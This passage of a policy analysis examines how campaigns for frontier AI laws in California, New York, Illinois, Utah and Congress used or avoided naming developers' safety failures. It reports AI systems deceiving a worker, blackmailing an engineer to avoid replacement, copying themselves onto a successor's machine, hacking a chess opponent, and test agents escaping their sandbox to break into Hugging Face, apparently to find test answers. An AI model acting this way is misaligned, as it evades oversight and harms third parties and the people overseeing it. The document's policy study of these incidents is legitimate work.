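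The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Kwon said it did not, and had only commented on how to align the bill with other standards. But in a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

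As far as is known, none of these subpoenas followed an accusation in support of a bill that OpenAI had broken a safety promise. When Encode announced the expanded SB 53 in July, it named OpenAI only as one of the companies whose commitments the bill would codify. The subpoenas are therefore weak evidence of what happens to campaigners who name a developer in a letter to a committee. They more strongly suggest that a group that criticizes a company elsewhere gains little protection by leaving it out of such a letter.

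Whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoenas burdened small groups. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. By 2026 the subpoenas were one reason other nonprofit leaders were uneasy about OpenAI, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

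Requests for private messages can also give sources good reason to fear talking. A current or former employee may tell an advocacy group about a safety lapse, only for the company to demand the conversation later. Encode refused such a request, but a source can't know in advance that a group will refuse or that a court will back it. Evidence of misconduct inside a developer often has to come from insiders, so these requests could do more harm to a campaign that depends on named failures than to one that relies on published test results.

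### Losing a potential supporter

Accusing a developer may plausibly make it less willing to endorse a campaign's bill, but neither California bill provides a clear example. OpenAI already opposed SB 1047 when its former employees published their five charges, so there was no OpenAI endorsement to lose. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, after a campaign that had accused no developer by name. This fits the theory, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to like the bill.

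Anthropic's endorsement shows that a company can tolerate unflattering evidence. In July, committee staff cited Anthropic's blackmail test as a sign of danger, though they didn't blame the company, and Anthropic supported the bill two months later.

Accusing one developer may do more damage to an endorsement from its rival. If the campaign for SB 53 had centered on Google's late model card, opponents could have dismissed Anthropic's support as an attempt to hurt a competitor. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in July 2025, opponents including the California Chamber of Commerce had already pointed to competing views within the industry and urged legislators to avoid "granting competitive advantages". Anthropic avoided the problem by praising its competitors' safety practices.

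A campaign that avoids citing a developer's failures can't count on the developer's cooperation in return. OpenAI asked Newsom's office for an exemption even though the sponsors' letters hadn't criticized it. The benefit of staying silent about a company depends on how likely it is to support the bill, so there is little benefit if the company is already working to weaken it.

### Arguing about the accusation

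Calvin told Goldman that he waited to speak out until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he had not wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". He then spoke out partly because OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had claimed that the company "worked to improve" the bill.

What followed suggests that Calvin's fear was reasonable. Within days people were arguing about whether the deputy had called ahead, what lawyers mean by "all" and who paid for Encode. These were fair questions about the subpoena, but the answers would not help a legislator decide whether developers should publish their safety tests. The voting was over by then, so the argument could not have defeated the bill. The September report on the subpoenas had not stopped the bill, though it revealed less.

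A company can also choose not to contest the charges against it. When former OpenAI employees made their charges in 2024, OpenAI, in its reported reply, disputed their account of its position on SB 1047 but did not address the charges. That avoided a long dispute over what had happened in India, but also gave the charges less publicity than such a dispute would have.

The risk depends heavily on which case a campaigner chooses. Whether Google broke its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what "deploy" means, and a witness with two minutes to speak could easily spend them on that. xAI missed the date it set for its safety framework, which takes one sentence to explain and leaves the company little to dispute. A campaigner who names a developer should choose a clear lapse like xAI's, even if a vaguer one seems more alarming.

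### Writing the rule for one company's lapse

Legislators who hear about one failure may write a rule that fits it too closely. The clause in the Oil Pollution Act that kept Exxon's ship out of Prince William Sound is an extreme case. But one company's conduct can also lead to a broader rule. OpenAI's exit agreements probably helped bring about SB 1047's whistleblower amendment, which protected employees of every developer the bill covered.

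A campaign focused on one developer's failure can lead to a rule that applies to every developer but solves too small a problem. If supporters of SB 53 had relied mainly on Google's delay, the obvious remedy would have been a deadline, which a developer could meet by publishing a nearly empty model card. Committee staff began from the broader complaint that the cards were uneven. The bill they analyzed called for the results of risk assessments as well as a publication date. A developer that used outside testers also had to disclose how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and how it had limited what they could say.

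The July amendments set a maximum penalty of only $10,000 for lateness that was unknowing and endangered nobody. Staff had more serious concerns, and a campaign focused on a late document might have drawn attention away from them.

Arguments about hazards can also distort a bill, since a legislator who hears mainly about biological weapons may neglect other dangers. A campaigner can correct that by describing more hazards. But a campaigner who has relied on one company's failure has a harder time explaining why the bill should do more than prevent a repeat of it.

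### Penalizing the developers that publish most

The July analysis unintentionally shows how openness can count against a company. In a passage on models that evade human oversight, staff gave four examples:

| Behavior | Source | Model named? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a hired worker to get past a test meant to block bots | OpenAI's system card | Yes, GPT-4 |
| Blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement | Anthropic's system card | Yes, Claude 4 |
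| Copying its own code onto the computer meant for its replacement | Outside researchers | No |
| Hacking an opponent to avoid losing at chess | Outside researchers | No |

Staff named only the two models whose developers had reported the behavior themselves. The section on the risks of frontier models cites no test results from Meta or xAI. The evidence shows only that OpenAI and Anthropic looked for deceptive behavior and published what they found, but a reader could easily conclude that their models are the most likely to deceive people.

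Staff weren't accusing either company, but a campaigner could use the same examples to do so, and a communications department might worry more about the headline than the context. As long as publication is voluntary, a developer can avoid that risk by publishing less, describing its results more vaguely or not running the test.

Chamber of Progress made a related argument against SB 53, writing that compulsory publication would raise "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms" and might discourage responsible companies from operating in California. Reputational risk is a stronger objection to naming companies over voluntary disclosures than to a law requiring disclosure, because under a law a company can't avoid an unflattering comparison by staying silent while its competitors publish. But SB 53 leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their own tests, so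 one that fears bad results can still choose easier ones.

Developers have an understandable incentive to react this way, but its strength is unknown, and there is little evidence that they have done so. After legislators' staff had used Anthropic's results, the company supported a law requiring publication. Google replaced its promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities with a weaker one after the criticism in spring 2025, but nothing shows that the criticism was the reason.

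Saying nothing about any developer would also do harm, because it would protect the worst performers. The evidence of danger would still come from companies that publish, while those that publish nothing would avoid both producing evidence and being criticized.

Criticism can also lead a company to disclose more. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms after Vox exposed them, and Achiam cited this as an example of the company recognizing and correcting a mistake. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Fortune reported that the card was missing, but this is weaker evidence because Google had already said more documentation was coming.

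Anyone can see that a document is missing without the developer's help, as The Midas Project did with xAI's overdue framework. Criticizing a company for a missing document does not punish openness, because the company can respond by publishing it. Campaigners could therefore sensibly cite what developers publish as evidence of danger, and accuse developers only of failing to publish what they promised. This approach would still miss much, because an outsider can notice a missing system card but not a test that nobody ran or a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

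The committee's July amendments also tried to protect candor by having the Attorney General publish a yearly summary of safety incidents and employees' reports without revealing which developer each one concerned. Anonymity gives companies less reason to hide an incident, but it also keeps the public from noticing repeated incidents at one company. The amendments partly addressed this by letting the Attorney General share the reports themselves with the governor and legislature.

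### Rating every developer by the same criteria

An industry-wide scorecard avoids some of these problems because it applies the same questions to every company. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the governor's experts cited, measures how much developers disclose. A company that publishes nothing gets a low score, so it no longer benefits from staying silent.

The experts expected public comparison to change companies' behavior. In a passage that committee staff quoted, they argued that once developers had to disclose their safety measures and outsiders had verified them, a company that fell short would attract scrutiny, producing a "race to the top". This prediction depends on customers, investors or officials caring about the differences. It also depends on the verification, because without it a company could improve its score by publishing more without becoming any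 safer.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. Its summer 2025 edition gave every company it graded a D or worse for planning against existential risks. This is the edition's most useful result for a campaign that wants rules for all developers, because it is specific enough to discuss in a hearing and no company's supporters can answer it by pointing to a rival that did well.

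A company can still challenge the choices behind a scorecard, such as which practices count, how much each is worth and which developers to include. Critics can also question who is doing the grading. OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute and asked Calvin about any coordination with it, in the same requests that covered Musk and Meta. The institute's index had ranked OpenAI second, which makes it hard to portray the grades as an attack on the company, but OpenAI evidently still didn't trust the institute.

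As with the Stanford index, a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. A campaigner who presents the full results doesn't have to single out a company, but a reporter can still focus on the one with the lowest grade.

The supporters of SB 53 made modest use of a scorecard. In their letter to the committee, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that some parts of the safety protocols the bill required came from the Stanford index, but they did not mention any company's score. They used the index as a source of questions that every developer should answer, and its connection to the governor's report made it safe to cite. The letter drew on the research behind the ratings but lost most of their concreteness, because legislators could not learn from it how badly any developer had done.

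## Frontier AI bills before and after the July 2026 disclosures

Supporters of SB 53 could have cited late reports and missed deadlines, but they knew of no case in which a developer's own AI had attacked another company. OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law two weeks before the disclosure, while Congress still hadn't passed one by early December, even though it could now point to a named developer's failure. This is the closest thing yet to a test of whether such a failure gets a frontier AI law passed, though a state legislature and Congress differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

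### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025. Its amended version has much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's passage alone doesn't show whether its supporters had accused a developer, but Bores's later defense of early action doesn't depend on an accusation. When he criticized the SB 1047 veto in 2026, he told Mission Local that people in national security prepare for attacks in advance so they can respond better.

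Illinois followed with SB 315, which applies its heaviest duties to the same group of large developers as SB 53. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of their safety practices. Most duties begin in January 2028, but a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

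The bill's two sponsors argued from the technology's dangers. Representative Daniel Didech told the House that the bill would protect the public against the most catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared the technology to the "wild, wild West" and said legislators couldn't repeat the minimal approach they had taken to social media (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

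Didech could also base the codification argument on existing statutes, whereas Senator Scott Wiener and his allies in California had only been able to cite companies' promises. Didech said the bill's provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", according to WAND's *AI regulation*. A company that must already publish a safety framework in California can hardly claim that publishing one in Illinois would ruin it. Legislators also take less risk in voting for the third such law than for the first.

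OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a voluntary framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

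The main objection came from TechNet, the trade association that had also opposed the California bills. It argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could carry them out, delayed the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Evidence that a developer had broken a promise would not have shown whether competent auditors existed.

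The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, with only Republicans voting against it. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. In press accounts of the debate, no supporter accuses a developer of a safety failure. These accounts cover only part of what legislators heard, so they are weaker evidence than a full transcript.

Critics did name OpenAI in Illinois that spring, but they objected to its lobbying. The company had backed SB 3444, another bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement". An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach at the time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called the company's blanket support an oversight and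 said it had never backed the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

This criticism may have made OpenAI more eager to be seen supporting SB 315. But it also had a commercial reason to like a bill that matched the laws it already had to follow, since large developers had complained about the prospect of inconsistent state rules.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. In his reported remarks, he named no developer and blamed Congress and the president for failing to act, saying many of them were captive to special interests. Didech said the harms were no longer theoretical, citing "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water utility. He didn't name the developer in either case or say that one had behaved badly. His examples were of people misusing the technology, so they don't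 quite count as unnamed references to developers' failures.

Didech also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. This evidence came from Anthropic's own disclosure, and the company sent representatives to the signing.

Illinois legislators therefore had real incidents to consider before July, though they apparently didn't need one that was a developer's fault. The law is good evidence that campaigns don't need to cite named developers' failures, but not that legislators will act on theory alone.

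### A bill that failed in Utah

Utah legislators considered a similar bill that winter, HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

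Political pressure, not a lack of evidence, stopped Fiefia, though a named failure might have helped him resist it. The letter came from a president of his own party, whose staff didn't want states to regulate AI in this way. Illinois, by contrast, had a Democratic governor who was happy to defy the White House. Differences like this make it hard to attribute a bill's success or failure to what its supporters said about a developer.

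### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In the same month as the White House letter, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect on January 1. Earlier critics had accused developers of breaking promises, but SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. The framework required safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

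OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

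The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the same documents, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defense. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model, so outsiders learned of that reading only once the model was out. A rule does very little to restrain a developer that can settle an ambiguity in its own favor on release day. But ambiguity makes a violation harder to prove. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

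Supporters of SB 315 could have cited this case to argue for annual audits, in which an independent firm would check whether a developer had followed its framework. In February, a small watchdog group had to do that checking from public documents. Yet the allegation doesn't appear in the press accounts of the Illinois debate. Calvin's comment came from one of SB 53's sponsors, but he was discussing compliance with an existing law, not asking legislators for a new one.

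OpenAI's support for SB 315 is one possible reason for the silence. Sponsors who had the company on their side had little to gain from accusing it of breaking the California law they had modeled their bill on. The allegation would also have been hard to explain in a short speech, because legislators would have had to understand how two risk categories interact.

The case also shows how little SB 53 requires. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project pointed out that a developer can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, which helped shape SB 315, saw the same limit in the Illinois audits. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed every step of its framework even if the model was still dangerous to release.

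### The July disclosures

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

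This was the kind of event that supporters of SB 1047 had warned about, though on a far smaller scale than the harms described in that bill. It was also a focusing event that clearly involved one company, OpenAI, but it became a named failure only when a speaker used it to accuse OpenAI of carelessness.

Evidence that OpenAI had been careless was incomplete. The company had detected irregular activity in May, but it let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate only for the 18 days from June 26 through July 13. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards and response had been. Anyone accusing the company of negligence would need to establish "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", which Calvin told Mission Local was still an open question.

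### Two bills on July 23

Members of the House introduced two frontier AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. At least one of the bills was already well advanced before the disclosure, so the timing does not show that the incident prompted it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish model cards, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the two had released on June 4, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan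 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte's explanation barely changed after the incident. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported him saying in June that AI "is advancing rapidly", so Congress needed a thoughtful approach. In July he began with the same observation and said regulation had to keep pace without undermining American innovation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him and his Republican cosponsor, Scott Franklin, and neither mentions OpenAI or Hugging Face.

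Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year.

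Lieu said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. He described the danger without naming a company, although the Hugging Face attack seems to be a very clear example of why a company should be able to shut its agents down.

The bill might not have applied to the attack. It defines an incident as something that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents had been in a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased. HotHardware concludes that the episode would fall outside the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats this as an open question. Lieu could reasonably argue that the test ended when the agents escaped it, but the bill's text doesn't clearly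 support him.

A bill designed around the incident would presumably have covered it. Lieu and Moran may have written most of the text before OpenAI's disclosure, or they may not have wanted to discourage companies from testing dangerous abilities. Either way, the incident probably did more to draw attention to their bill than to shape its contents.

### California's August hearing

California had a similar problem with a law already in force. At a hearing of the Assembly privacy committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law requires reports of only a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

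Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who still chaired the committee, complained more broadly that it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's incident-reporting thresholds when the legislature passed it.

After the state's answer, critics could cite OpenAI's failure as a real case that SB 53 was too narrow to cover. Before July, they had only hypothetical ones. The public knew about the failure because OpenAI had chosen to publish it. Reuters later connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. The company hadn't disclosed that incident, and SB 53 didn't cover it either.

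Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible but uncertain, because the bill's reporting duty for failed controls would have applied only if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Calvin made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have given the state a head start on mandatory audits and measures to prevent a loss of control.

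Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be stronger. OpenAI had already endorsed a stronger law in Illinois in May, though the attack may still have changed its leaders' position. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack.

### From OpenAI to the industry

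Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, made the clearest attempt to write the incident into a bill. In August he sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, and he wanted the committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Like the expansion of SB 1047's whistleblower protections after the reports about OpenAI's exit agreements, this was a specific change in response to a named developer's failure, though Subramanyam had only proposed it.

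On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for details of the attack and of other incidents in which models had gone "rogue". The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

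Ten House members, three of them Republicans, blamed the industry in a September 15 letter to the chamber's leaders. They wrote that recent disclosures from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "profound implications for economic and national security", and they called for legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the letter, and the signers included Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu and Franklin.

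The letter faults OpenAI for not knowing for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and concludes that the country can't rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported. The remedy it seeks would apply to all developers, not just OpenAI.

Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures made that step easier. With three companies involved, a legislator could not easily dismiss the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. The signers could also present the problem as a common one without deciding which company was worst.

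The House letter and the Senate inquiries differ partly because their purposes differed. Hawley wanted facts about a particular attack, so he had to address the company that had them. Beyer and his colleagues wanted a law that covered every developer, and naming only OpenAI would have weakened their case. A campaign can use the findings of an investigation into one company without focusing on that company.

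In early September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three state laws, also asked leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They called the behavior of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The three addressed this appeal to the companies rather than to a legislature. They said it was no replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Although they have the best record of passing frontier AI laws, they responded to a dramatic incident by asking for another voluntary commitment.

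### What had become law by December

By early December, three states had frontier AI laws, all enacted before the July disclosures. Congress had passed none.

| Law or bill | Relation to the July disclosures | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed before | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed before | Signed December 2025 and since amended |
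| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed two weeks before | Most duties begin in 2028 |
| Utah's HB 286 | Failed before | Fiefia plans to bring it back |
| FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a June draft | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced two days after | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Not passed |

Congress had several reasons for delay. On July 29, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on a package of AI bills because its members couldn't reach a bipartisan agreement. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, planned to spend September on children's online safety instead. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on a bill about catastrophic risk. In the House, Brett Guthrie, whose committee had to approve the FRONTIER Act, said of a comprehensive AI bill, "I'm not sure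 if we'll get there before the election." The law firm Buchanan describes these negotiations.

Legislators also disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted it to, but in June, 203 state legislators had opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. Evidence about OpenAI's agents couldn't settle this dispute, because both sides could agree that the attack was serious and still disagree about whether California should be allowed to respond to it.

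President Donald Trump was another obstacle. He called fears about AI a "hoax" the day before the date on the ten House members' letter. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress partly to his opposition to regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had nearly gone by September 16. House leaders then canceled a day of votes and began the election recess early.

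Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which changed the prospects for legislation in 2027, though Trump could still veto their bills. House Democrats chose Lieu for a leadership post, and he wanted to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended in January. San Francisco voters elected Wiener to the House.

Trahan was meanwhile revising the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build more capable ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released a summary on November 19 but still hadn't published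 the full text ten days later. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted that there was still no comprehensive federal law on December 2.

### What the incident changed

The disclosures affected the content of proposals more clearly than votes. Besides Subramanyam's containment language, legislators proposed several measures that closely fit the attack on Hugging Face. One bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and another from Trahan, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report a loss of control over autonomous agents.

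The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, lists the ability to enter secured systems without authorization as one of its criteria for superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these proposals and connects the interest in cybersecurity to recent breaches by AI agents. But some of the ideas may predate the breaches, since hacking had been a standard example in the hazard argument since SB 1047.

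Political interest also grew. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November. House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Both developments can make a law more likely but don't guarantee one.

The comparison between Illinois and Congress is strong evidence that campaigns for frontier AI laws don't need to cite named developers' failures. Illinois passed a stricter law than California's with support from both parties before OpenAI's disclosure, apparently without an accusation against any developer. The record in Congress is evidence against a stronger claim, that a serious failure by a named developer is enough to produce a law quickly.

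The lack of a federal law by early December doesn't show that the failure OpenAI disclosed was useless. Congress took about eight months to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and almost as long to pass Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron's bankruptcy. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and members had spent much of that time campaigning. The earlier scandals also helped bills that were closer to passage. The Senate had already approved a drug bill before the deaths, while Obernolte and Trahan had only a draft that members of both parties had criticized.

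If the new Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the incidents contributed. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about data centers, which voters restricted through more than 40 ballot measures, rather than about an attack on Hugging Face.
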